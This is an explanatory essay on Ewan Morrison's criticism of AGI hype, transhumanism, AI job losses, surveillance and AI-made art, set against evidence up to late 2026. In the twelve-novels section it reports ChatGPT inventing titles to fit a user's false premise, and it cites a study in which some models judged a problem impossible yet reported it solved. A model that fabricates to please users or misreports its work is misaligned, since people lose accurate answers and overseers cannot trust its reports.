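# Ewan Morrison's Criticism of AI Hype and AGI Claims

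## Who Ewan Morrison is and where he has written about AI

Ewan Morrison (born 1968) is a Scottish novelist, screenwriter and essayist who criticizes the artificial intelligence industry. He argues that the leading AI companies raise money by promising a machine with human-level intelligence, and that their present methods will not produce one. He also thinks the far more limited AI already on sale is enough to put people out of work and to help governments and companies control them.

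Morrison studied at Glasgow School of Art and worked as a writer and director in film and television from 1990 to 2004. His first novel, *Swung*, came out in 2007. *Nina X* (2019), the journal of a woman who escapes from the commune-cult she grew up in, won the Saltire Society's fiction award. *For Emma* (2025) is his novel about AI. In *Where are we headed, in a world shaped by AI?*, a review for the British Psychological Society, Orchard (2025) explains that the novel consists of video diaries a father addresses to his dead daughter, a gifted scientist who worked in "Big Tech". She died in a secret brain-chip experiment, the company covered it up, and the father intends to kill its chief executive and himself.

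### Failed utopias and Silicon Valley

Morrison wrote about cults and utopias long before *For Emma*. *Ewan Morrison*, his author page at the publisher Leamington Books, lists cults, idealism and extremism among the usual subjects of his fiction. He has belonged to groups he later called cults, including a far-left party and a New Age group. In 2016 he gave a TEDx talk on the history of utopian projects and their outcomes. In August 2020 he published an essay on utopian fiction in the magazine Areo. His *Articles* page summarises it with the claim that "we can't even imagine a better world", let alone put one into practice. In March 2023 he published *12 Signs That Someone May Be Involved With a Cult* in Psychology Today.

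Two years after the cult article, Morrison was using the same vocabulary about technology companies. In interviews from 2025, he calls the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil a "messianic" guru and describes Silicon Valley's optimism as "cult-like" and its beliefs as "quasi-religious". In his February 2026 essay *The AI Backlash Is Real. And It's Winning*, he calls the companies' confidence in their own methods "blind faith". These words describe how people hold a belief and leave open whether it is true, since people can also hold a correct forecast with religious fervour.

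Morrison's vocabulary draws on his experience of the end of communism. He told Bram Gieben, in *The Juggernaut Can Be Stopped*, that he had once been a card-carrying communist and later a neo-Marxist. Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, he attended the farewell party of the Communist Party of Great Britain in a small room near Glasgow Central station, where ten communists in their late sixties were drinking alone or dancing to an accordion. He admired them for accepting that the planned economy, which he regards as the true foundation of Marxism, had failed, and for disbanding. He thinks much of the left has since kept acting out old forms of rebellion without a workable plan.

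He gave the novelist Irvine Welsh a longer history in *Welcome to the Useless Class*, an interview for the magazine Huck. He said the French and American revolutions replaced the Christian belief that human beings are fallen with the idea that they have no fixed nature. If so, planners can make new people to fit a new society. Communism and fascism both tried this, and Morrison puts the dead at a hundred million. By the 1990s people seemed to have learned the lesson, and much of the art of the time treated human beings as flawed and beyond fixing. In his account, Silicon Valley never accepted this, and he thinks refugees from the failed Californian utopia of the 1960s helped to found it. He cites John Perry Barlow of the Grateful Dead, who told governments in his 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that they had no sovereignty online. Morrison sees Elon Musk's brain chips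 and Kurzweil's hopes of digital immortality as the same project, and expects it to end in a "more controlling totalitarianism".

The parallel is loose as history. The American founders hardly believed that people could be perfected. James Madison defended the checks in their constitution on the ground that men are not angels. Silicon Valley was also an electronics centre, with substantial military funding, before the counterculture arrived. The parallel works better as a political warning. The record of the planned economies is a reason to distrust people who propose to redesign society, and to ask who will hold power if they succeed. It has no bearing on whether a particular kind of software can reach human-level ability, which needs technical evidence.

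### AGI, narrow AI and the other terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Developers of these models take an enormous amount of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. When a user asks a question, the model generates one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the answer is complete.

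In the February 2026 essay, Morrison calls large language models "pattern and next token predictors". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the critics he cites there, gave a fuller account in May 2025. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus discusses an AI-written biography that called the actor Harry Shearer British, though Shearer comes from Los Angeles. He explains that words for actors and comedians often appear near the word "British" in the training text, so the system produced a likely phrase and never checked it. This is a fair account of one way such systems go wrong. Morrison and the AI companies disagree on a separate question, which is whether prediction, at sufficient scale and with enough further training, can amount to reasoning.

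Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed test for it. Fortune (2025) noted that definitions differ, usually ranging from human-level to superhuman capabilities. It also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that his company had not built AGI and would not release it the following month. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had already arrived. Jackson reported in *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term nearly thirty years ago, agreed with Huang.

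Morrison has used "AGI" in two ways. Speaking to Welsh in 2025, he rejected the idea that a "vast AGI superintelligence" with exponentially more intelligence and power than humans was coming. In the 2026 essay, he treats AGI as another name for human-level intelligence, and superintelligence as a further stage that AGI would reach by reprogramming itself. The second usage is closer to the common one and is much easier to meet. A machine could match human intelligence and still be nothing like the superintelligence he dismissed in 2025, so anyone testing his prediction first has to settle which meaning it concerns.

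Morrison calls today's AI "narrow AI." Engineers ordinarily use the term for a system that does one kind of task, such as a chess program or a spam filter, but Morrison also applies it to chatbots, which draft letters, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. He uses "narrow" to mean something closer to "without understanding." In the Huck interview, he speaks of "dumb AI" that talks like a customer services bot. When he claims that today's systems are limited, he assumes part of what he has to show by calling them narrow. His worry about surveillance does not depend on the label, since a camera network can track people without understanding them.

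Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) writes that transhumanists believe the mind is reducible to information, which is more basic than its biology. If a person is a pattern of information, a computer could store that pattern after the body dies, which is why some transhumanists expect to live forever. Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines by 2045, in an event he calls the singularity.

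Morrison told Gieben that he invented none of the technology in *For Emma*. He said he took devices that existed in 2025 and developed them as Kurzweil and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, co-founders of the World Transhumanist Association, had imagined. He attacks Pearce hardest. According to Morrison, Pearce wants to re-engineer humans and all other animals so that they can neither suffer nor inflict suffering, which would require so much genetic change that every original species would cease to exist. Morrison calls the human part of this "mass genocide", but the term doesn't fit even his own description of the plan, which is to change living things through bioengineering to spare them pain. It is easier to defend his underlying objection that a movement that sees ordinary human frailty as a fault to correct may end up with little regard for the people who have it.

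Accelerationism is the view that society should speed up technological change. Its Silicon Valley form is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Morrison told Gieben that its followers want technology to reach an "escape velocity" at which no state can regulate it, after which superintelligent machines build a new civilisation and there is no way back. He added that they believe in "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can come true if enough people invest in it. This is an opponent's summary and describes the far end of the movement, since many people who want AI to advance faster don't want it to escape the law.

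He traces the idea to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, an experimental group at Warwick in the 1990s, and to two thinkers who worked there and then fell out. Nick Land came to hold that capitalism and technology have fused and that nobody can stop them. Morrison quotes his line that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Mark Fisher developed a left-wing version, in which the techno-capitalist machine will crash and people can then build something better from the wreckage, with a universal basic income and technology that frees them from labour. Morrison thinks both men were wrong because each treats the process as something to wait out. He calls waiting for the crash "sitting on our hands and hoping". He argues that people can stop the machine, or at least slow it down, and in the Huck interview he calls those who try "decelerationists".

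### His public statements on AI

The earliest piece on AI in Morrison's list of his articles appeared either in Areo on 13 December 2022 or in the Daily Sceptic on 21 February 2023; the list's layout makes it unclear which. According to its summary, we should worry about "being controlled by much less intelligent machines" rather than about AIs becoming sentient. Either way, he had published this concern about two years before *For Emma*. A neighbouring entry, from around the same time, is about a future of cultural stagnation, for which he blames the big technology companies. His suspicion of technology in general goes back further. In March 2019 he warned in Quillette that new "technologies-of-forgetting" were helping totalitarianism to return.

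There is little record of what Morrison said about AI over the next two years. He has an X account, @MrEwanMorrison, and a Substack newsletter called UNTOPIA; Leamington Books links to both. Queer Majority's *Ewan Morrison*, a contributor's note, describes his Twitter account as "busy" and lists technology, history and art among its subjects. But none of his posts about AI from 2023 or 2024 could be found, either directly or quoted in articles, and neither could any audience figures. It is therefore unclear when he first dismissed AGI as hype, whether he ever took the prospect more seriously, or what he thought of chatbots as they spread. He told Welsh that he had argued with Pearce on X, but did not date or quote the exchange.

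Most of Morrison's recorded remarks on AI come from 2025, when he was promoting his novel *For Emma*. The Huck interview appeared before the novel's publication on 25 March. In it he calls talk of superintelligence "snake-oil", says that narrow AI is what worries him, and urges readers to prepare for the loss of their work and to campaign against the technology. He admits that he was rooting for the father in *For Emma* while writing it and felt the father's violence was justified. He also says that such attacks can make things worse, and asks readers not to be tempted by "solitary desperate acts". Welsh was a friendly interviewer who had supported Morrison's writing for years, and his praise for *For Emma* appears on the publisher's page.

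The Glasgow Review of Books published Gieben's interview on 25 March, and the Scottish magazine Bella Caledonia republished it on 23 May. The interview needs some care as a source because Gieben presents it as a secret recording from a future police state, with a book-burning in 2028, and the two men sometimes speak of 2025 as if it were already past. Morrison's history of accelerationism and his memories of the communists' party are clearly sincere. His remarks on how far surveillance and brain implants have spread are closer to the fiction and are not reliable as a factual report.

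Morrison also gave several podcast and shorter interviews during the same round of publicity. On Keen On America, in an episode listed without a date, he described an "AI wedge" that starts small and gradually drives people apart. His example was internet dating, which he said began as a novelty and became something people depend on, until some young people no longer wanted to meet anyone without an app. Eventually, in his account, AI replaces the other person altogether. In an interview for 3:AM Magazine, the writer Chris Kelso asked him whether AI is wholly insidious. In June he discussed technology and storytelling on The Story Blender's *Ep. 23-2025* (2025).

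Improve the News Foundation's *Ewan Morrison*, a page that collects his claims, lists his 6 December 2025 prediction that Musk's company SpaceX would miss the late-2026 launch window for Mars. The page does not name the platform where he made it. The prediction is about rockets rather than AI, but it fits his low opinion of Musk's forecasts.

His latest dated statement on AI is the essay that Bella Caledonia published on 22 February 2026, in which he urges local communities to block data centres. The magazine's introduction credits him with the slogan "You slop, you flop", about AI-made entertainment. The essay is his most detailed treatment of the technology, and the only one of these texts that explains at length why he thinks large language models cannot lead to AGI. He calls that view contentious and says he reached it by studying the models and listening to specialists. It is unknown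 how he views the progress in AI since February 2026.

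## Why he calls AGI a sales pitch

Morrison made his case against AGI mainly in the two long interviews he gave in early 2025 to promote *For Emma*, though he did not lay it out step by step. In his view, technology leaders need billions from investors and raise the money by promising superintelligence. They took the promise from science fiction and transhumanism, and it seems credible because enough people have agreed to believe in it. They also call human beings "algorithms", which lowers the standard a machine has to meet. He therefore told Welsh that talk of a coming superintelligence is "snake-oil hype talk".

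These premises all concern the people who make the claim, not the software. If true, they give the public a reason to distrust what AI companies say about the future, but they cannot show that the companies are wrong. Morrison seems to have noticed this gap, since he added a technical argument about next-token prediction in his February 2026 essay.

### The motive for the promise

The premise about money is easy to support. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. OpenAI was losing money at the time and depended on investors, so a promise of that size plainly helped.

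But a seller's motive does not make a claim false. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work. The motive is a reason to give a company's word little weight and to look for evidence it does not control, such as an independent trial. A sales motive also cannot explain why people with nothing to sell hold the same belief. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of machines that may outsmart people. Morrison had a motive too, since he made these remarks while promoting a novel about the evils of the AI industry, but that does not refute him either.

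"Snake oil" is a stronger charge than "hype" because it implies that the seller knows the product doesn't work. Morrison described technology leaders differently to Gieben, saying they act on "collective faith" and try to force superintelligence into existence by believing in it. A person who believes that may be wrong, but is not a fraud. The industry may well include both frauds and believers, but proving fraud would take evidence that executives privately doubt what they tell investors, and Morrison offers none in either interview.

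### Hyperstition

The word "hyperstition" combines "hyper" and "superstition" and came out of Nick Land's circle at Warwick. Land's example was cyberspace. Novelists invented the idea, it attracted investment, and the investment turned it into something people use every day.

Morrison described it to Gieben as the "big motivating idea" behind AI, transhumanism and effective accelerationism. He compared it to the "law of attraction", the self-help doctrine that people can gain wealth or health by picturing it, which he associates with Oprah Winfrey. He says Silicon Valley has combined this with its own utopianism, and that figures such as Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote a "techno-optimist" manifesto, now preach the combination.

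Morrison's account of where some of the ideas came from is well supported. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres dates modern transhumanism to the late 1980s and early 1990s. He writes that its followers cared about AI because they saw redesigning humanity as an engineering problem that a superintelligent machine could solve for them. This is good evidence that transhumanists wanted superintelligence before anyone knew how to build it, but weak evidence about whether anyone can. Rocketry succeeded even though two of its founders, Robert Goddard and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, took inspiration from the science fiction of H. G. Wells and Jules Verne.

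Hyperstition has a deeper problem as a criticism. Some beliefs can come true through people's behavior alone. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A belief in AGI has to work through a longer chain. The story attracts investors, their money pays for chips and researchers, the researchers build better models, and those models make the story more convincing to the next investors. Each link is ordinary cause and effect, and the loop stops if the research stops producing results. The blood-testing company Theranos had a compelling story and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its machine still could not do what its founder had promised.

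Morrison calls superintelligence imaginary, but if he is right that Silicon Valley works by hyperstition, that process may make it real. To rule this out, he would have to show that the research must fail however much money goes into it. His advice to discourage investment in AI makes most sense if he suspects that money affects whether the research succeeds.

### Musk's brain implants

One forecast Morrison mentioned to Gieben can be partly checked. He quoted Musk's prediction that hundreds of people would have a brain implant from Musk's company Neuralink in a few years, perhaps tens of thousands within five years and millions within ten. Morrison also said that Musk planned to have 20 to 30 human test subjects in 2025, and added, "We shall see."

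Morrison's doubt looks justified. Neuralink's first implant recipient was Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man from Arizona, on 28 January 2024. 中财网's *Neuralink临床突破加速 人机协同产业化提速* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal, put the number of cases since then at about 21 in September 2026. It is a thin source and the figure may have been some months old, but no better count could be found. On that number, Musk's plan for 2025 came true only if nearly all the operations took place by the end of that year. Hundreds of recipients in "a few years" is still possible, but tens of thousands by about 2030 would require at least 475 times as many as now. The same item gives 2029 as the company's target for approval of its first product, and until then nearly everyone with an implant will be a trial volunteer.

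Neuralink's device is real, though. In July 2026 the company showed a trial participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought, forwards, backwards and around corners, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company. 钛媒体 treats the demonstration as a sign of feasibility and notes that Neuralink still has to prove the implant safe, stable and effective for wider medical use. Meanwhile the company's valuation has kept rising. The belief that people will fuse with machines has raised money for Neuralink, and that money has paid for a device that helps paralysed people, though it has not produced the fusion itself.

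People still describe the implant as far more capable than it is. The journalist Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE, calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg and imagines him with AI "fused right into his brain". But Vance also explains that the implant's fine threads carry electrodes into the motor cortex, which directs movement, and pick up the electrical activity that accompanies an intention to move. The implant sends these signals wirelessly to a computer, which moves a cursor. This lets Arbaugh control a computer much better than he could with the stick he used to hold in his mouth, but it doesn't put a language model in his head.

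### Calling humans algorithms

Morrison complained to Welsh that scientists have long called people "biological machines" and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari now calls them "algorithms". He said the effect is "lowering the bar of what it means to be human". If people are only computers made of flesh, the gap between them and machines looks small, and investors can expect a quick return on closing it.

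This is a plausible account of salesmanship, but Harari is an odd example of it, since he sells books, many of them full of warnings about AI, and has no model to finance. More importantly, the usual tests of AGI do not depend on any theory of what people are. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A philosopher who thinks humans have souls and one who thinks they are algorithms can both check whether a system meets that definition. The premise does matter for digital immortality, which Morrison attacks in the same passage, because it depends on treating a person as information.

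OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is a better example of a lowered bar. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. A very good advertising business could reach that figure, so this definition lowers the bar for AGI without redefining humanity.

The transhumanist David Pearce is an awkward case for Morrison. Morrison told Welsh that he had argued with Pearce on X, mentioning him just after saying that transhumanists want to fuse people with machines. But the plan Morrison then attacked was biological, and so is the one in Pearce's own postings, collected in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025). Pearce wants to edit the genes of humans and other animals so that pleasant states of differing intensity do the signalling that pain does now. He would make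 predators into plant-eaters and use contraception to keep their former prey from overrunning the land. Like Morrison, he thinks chatbots don't have minds. He regards large language models as "zombies" and "digital mind" as a contradiction in terms. He also doubts that ordinary digital computers can support what he calls "full-spectrum superintelligence", because he thinks they cannot bind many separate sensations into one experience, as a conscious mind does.

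Morrison and Pearce disagree about suffering. Morrison accused Pearce of planning a mass genocide, but Pearce had used the same phrase years earlier to reject the idea. In Qualia Computing's *Should humans wipe out all carnivorous animals* (2015), he said that his view was not an argument for killing carnivores and called it a case for "dietary reform". Morrison's fear that the original species would disappear still has some basis, because Pearce has suggested that people digitally immortalise "Darwinian life", meaning every living thing, and then "retire its organic predecessor".

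### What the models could do by December 2026

Whether AGI is hype depends heavily on what the word means. The companies only need to promise human-level ability to make their sales pitch, while Morrison's denial is easiest to defend when AGI means a "vast" superintelligence. He moved between the two meanings in a single interview, first dismissing the vast superintelligence and then telling Welsh that the companies were exaggerating how close they were to "human level artificial intelligence or AGI". Of these two claims, only the second can be tested against events.

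A few weeks earlier, Altman had written in *Reflections* that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and significantly change what companies produce. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further that same month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive, most likely in 2026 or 2027.

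Altman was roughly right about the agents, at least in software, where by December 2026 they often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. How much they changed companies' output is harder to say. Amodei's window has another year left, and mathematics is his best evidence so far. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long any computer must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers found simpler versions within days.

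On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are mathematical rules that move the points of a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude built an operator that maps no such part into itself.

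These results bear on the argument from motive. Anthropic and OpenAI have every commercial reason to boast about them, but a proof checker verifies each step mechanically, so its result doesn't depend on either company's interests. The models could not have copied the answers from their training text, because nobody had found them before. Morrison's 2025 phrase "Dumb AI that talks to you like a customer services bot" is no longer a serious description of such systems.

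However, mathematics suits machines because a computer can check the answers. Developers can let a model practise on enormous numbers of problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. They have no comparable automatic check for a novel or a legal settlement.

AI models also fail in places most people would not expect. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. Most of the mistakes involved seeing rather than reasoning.

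A gap of about eleven points matters a good deal at work. Suppose a job has twenty steps, a model gets each one right 97% of the time, and nobody checks its work. If the errors are independent, the model will fail at nearly half of such jobs, because its chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Actual results may be better, since real errors tend to cluster on the hard steps and agents can often catch their own mistakes.

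The size of the problem depends on the model. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on their analysis of satellite images of changing land, asking each model the same 226 questions three times. Each of the six leading models got between 11 and 28 questions right on some passes and wrong on others. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, did so on 100. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 193 questions right on all three passes, but it got 20 others wrong every time, so asking again would not help with those.

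The evidence on vision is also mixed. Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy. But the best models beat people on some of the spatial judgments in *FlowBench* (2026). On questions that depended on a threshold, such as how many objects count as near another, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. This comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

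Amodei's "almost all things" is therefore still too strong, because a machine that proves famous theorems still sometimes misreads a picture that any adult could read. Morrison's position has held up less well. By the modest definition, human-level AI is close enough that calling it snake oil is a mistake, even if the remaining progress takes longer than the companies expect. Only his rejection of the vast superintelligence still holds, mainly because nobody has built one.

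### The twelve novels

His best-known evidence is a small experiment. He told Emine Saner, for a June 2025 Guardian article, that he had asked ChatGPT to name his 12 novels when he had written only nine. ChatGPT made up the other three, including *Nine Inches Pleases a Lady*, a title it seems to have taken from a bawdy poem by Robert Burns. He concluded that he could not trust such systems with the truth.

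Much of the error came from the number in his question. The model was continuing a text in which Morrison had already written 12 novels, so after it had listed nine real titles, another title was a more likely continuation than an objection. The real titles gave it a pattern to follow, and its training text included plenty of Scottish literature to borrow from.

Training makes this worse. Kalai and colleagues point out in the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats admitting uncertainty whenever *p* is above zero. Developers who select models by these scores end up with models that guess.

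Morrison's test shows that ChatGPT could accept a false statement from a user and invent facts to fit it, which is a serious fault in anything people use for research. It shows less about how much information the model had about his work, because he did not also ask the neutral question, "Which novels has Ewan Morrison written?" A correct answer would have meant the fault lay in its tendency to agree with users, while more invented titles would have meant it lacked the information. One conversation in 2025 cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither would tell us much about whether later systems could reach human-level ability.

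A current chatbot can search the web and find Morrison's bibliography, which should make this mistake rarer. But models still tend to go along with bad questions. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes tests that paired impossible problems with solvable versions. Some models identified a problem as impossible and still reported it as solved. That is arguably worse than Morrison's case, since ChatGPT may not have had the information that he had written only nine novels.

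## Job losses, surveillance and AI-made art

Morrison's other main claim is that AI can do harm without being clever. He told Welsh that "limited narrow AI" already gives technologists the tools to build oppressive surveillance societies, and that AI had begun "relentlessly culling jobs". DLS Reviews uses almost the same phrase about jobs in its synopsis of *Shadowspheres*, the book of essays and stories he published with Chris Kelso in February 2026.

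### How a mediocre machine can take a job

AI could be a poor imitation of a person and still replace people, because employers look at cost as well as quality. Suppose a firm pays a copywriter £30,000 a year and could use a chatbot for £300. If the chatbot's duller copy loses the firm £10,000 in sales, the firm still gains £19,700 by switching. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow similarly argues that AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can convince your boss to replace you with it.

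Morrison's examples come from people he knows. A graphic artist gave up, unable to compete with systems trained on artists' own work. A 23-year-old who wants to write scripts asks him on X every week whether it is "over". A journalist began looking for another career after seeing how well the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote copy, though this example fits poorly with Morrison's view that the technology is dumb.

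In his February 2026 essay, Morrison says that artists, designers, musicians and coders are losing income to "cost cutting AI slop", but he also cites a study in which AI agents failed at 97% to 98% of real work tasks. He doesn't name the study, but the figure matches the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. They gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Those agents are now more than a year old, but the two claims were compatible even then, because an artist can lose small illustration jobs to AI at a magazine that still hires artists for its covers.

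### Surveillance

Morrison is more convincing on surveillance, which used to take an enormous amount of labour. He told Welsh that his father, a Scottish poet, wrote a poem supporting the nationalist paramilitary leader Major Boothby, and that the police reportedly found it among Boothby's possessions. Years later, a friend of a friend in the Blair government told the family that the security services had a huge file on his father, with many transcribed phone calls. Morrison guesses the calls were about things like the World Cup and the weather. The story is third-hand, but in those days somebody had to listen to a tapped call and type it out, which software now does for almost nothing.

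Better evidence comes from Xinjiang in western China, where the police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to produce lists of people to investigate. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin about one week in June 2017. The system had listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training". This was five years before ChatGPT, and simple software was enough because the police were willing to act on its lists.

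Morrison's own Chinese example is weaker. He says the social credit system already uses algorithms to hand out "micro-punishments and rewards", but China has no single national score for its citizens. Much of the system consists of blacklists and records on companies. People on one blacklist can't buy plane tickets because they defied court orders to pay their debts.

He told Gieben that people also consent to being monitored, for instance when joggers wear devices that send their heartbeat and location to a company. That is a real risk, though a jogger can take the device off. People have less choice about police cameras. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests. Whether such a system becomes oppressive depends mostly on whom the police put on the watchlist and whether a court can stop them.

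### The "useless class" and the 85 million jobs

On jobs, Morrison relies on forecasts by people he otherwise distrusts. He suggested to Welsh that readers "assume the worst" and take the warnings of Yuval Noah Harari and Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, at face value. This is sensible advice for a worried freelancer, since a second skill is useful even if the forecast is wrong, but it is an odd way to treat evidence. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Doctorow writes that AI companies promise investors a machine that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Forecasts of mass job losses are therefore part of the sales pitch too, yet Morrison accepts them while rejecting forecasts of AGI.

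Harari described a "useless class" in *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. He asked what people would do once unconscious algorithms could do almost everything better than they can. That premise is close to the usual definition of AGI, so Morrison can't easily reject AGI and keep Harari's conclusion. Narrow AI could eliminate an occupation, and many people might never find work as good again. But they would be unemployable only if machines were also better at whatever other work they moved into. Morrison says Harari "declared" that this would happen, but Harari presented his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies.

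Morrison accurately quotes the Forum's estimate, from its *Future of Jobs Report 2020*, that 85 million jobs may be displaced by 2025, but he leaves out its companion estimate that 97 million new roles may emerge from the same changes. The Forum based both numbers on a survey of nearly 300 large employers about their plans, conducted two years before ChatGPT was released. A newer edition, published in January 2025, was already available when Morrison spoke to Welsh. In it, the Forum expected 92 million jobs to disappear and 170 million to appear by 2030 from all causes. It attributed only 9 million of the losses and 11 million of the gains to AI and information processing.

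Morrison has good reason to care about the losses alone rather than the net figure, since a new job for a data analyst in Bangalore is little comfort to a translator in Glasgow who has lost theirs. The 85 million figure can't be checked directly because nobody counts the jobs that machines displace worldwide. But the world has roughly 3.7 billion workers, so losing 85 million jobs without replacing them would have raised the unemployment rate by more than two percentage points. The International Labour Organization put the global rate at about 5% in 2025, lower than in 2020.

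### What has happened to employment

American data from 2026 show nothing like a "tsunami" of job losses, the word Morrison borrowed from Schwab. HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, though few laid-off designers can become electricians.

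The layoff count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. The count also leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring spree after the pandemic.

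Freelancers don't appear in the layoff figures either. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied the online marketplace Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023). In the months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the affected occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. Those with a record of high-quality work were no less affected.

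Morrison is roughly right about which occupations AI is affecting, but wrong, at least so far, about the scale of the job losses. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology sector, and his friends work in some of those fields.

### The survey of novelists

The best evidence about Morrison's own profession comes from a 2025 survey by Clementine Collett at the University of Cambridge, who questioned 258 published novelists in the UK and 74 people in the industry, such as editors and literary agents. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income.

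The 51% measures how worried novelists are, and worried novelists may have been more willing to answer. It is weak evidence about what will happen, since novelists have no special knowledge of future software or of what readers will buy. The 39%, or about 100 people, is more useful because it concerns something that has already happened to them. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) gives some of the causes, including competition from AI-generated books and imitations sold under real authors' names. Novelists had also lost other work that supports their fiction, which matters a great deal because few of them live on their novels. Still, it is hard for a writer to know whether AI is the reason a book sold badly or a client stopped calling.

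Of the novelists, 33% said they used AI, mostly for tasks they considered non-creative, such as finding information. Of all respondents, 66% said romance writers were "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. Respondents thought literary fiction, which is closer to what Morrison writes, was the safest.

### "You slop, you flop"

Morrison's slogan about AI-made entertainment, "You slop, you flop", is much more hopeful than his view of jobs. In their introduction to his essay, the editors of Bella Caledonia call it a viral meme that he coined and say it warns that audiences reject formulaic, soulless AI work. They may well be right that he coined it, since nobody else seems to claim the phrase. But they give no date or link, and no post of his containing it has turned up, so its first use on X and the size of its audience are unknown.

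The word "slop" is older than the slogan. In *Spam, junk … slop?*, Willison repeats what he told the Guardian for a May 2024 article, that people needed a name for AI content published without review, just as they had needed the word "spam". If "slop" simply means bad AI work, the slogan means little more than that bad work fails, so it is a real prediction only if it covers AI-made work in general.

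The eleven comments under the essay discuss AI and the essay as a whole, not the slogan. One reader called it a "superb article". Another passed the essay to people who work in AI and reported, without listing the errors, that they found it factually inaccurate. Two other readers replied that this summary looked as if AI had written it.

State of AI's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* predicts instead that the big fights will come when audiences enjoy an AI-assisted work and then object to how it was made. Experiments with readers fit this prediction better than they fit Morrison's slogan. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers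 rated the AI poems higher overall but gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI.

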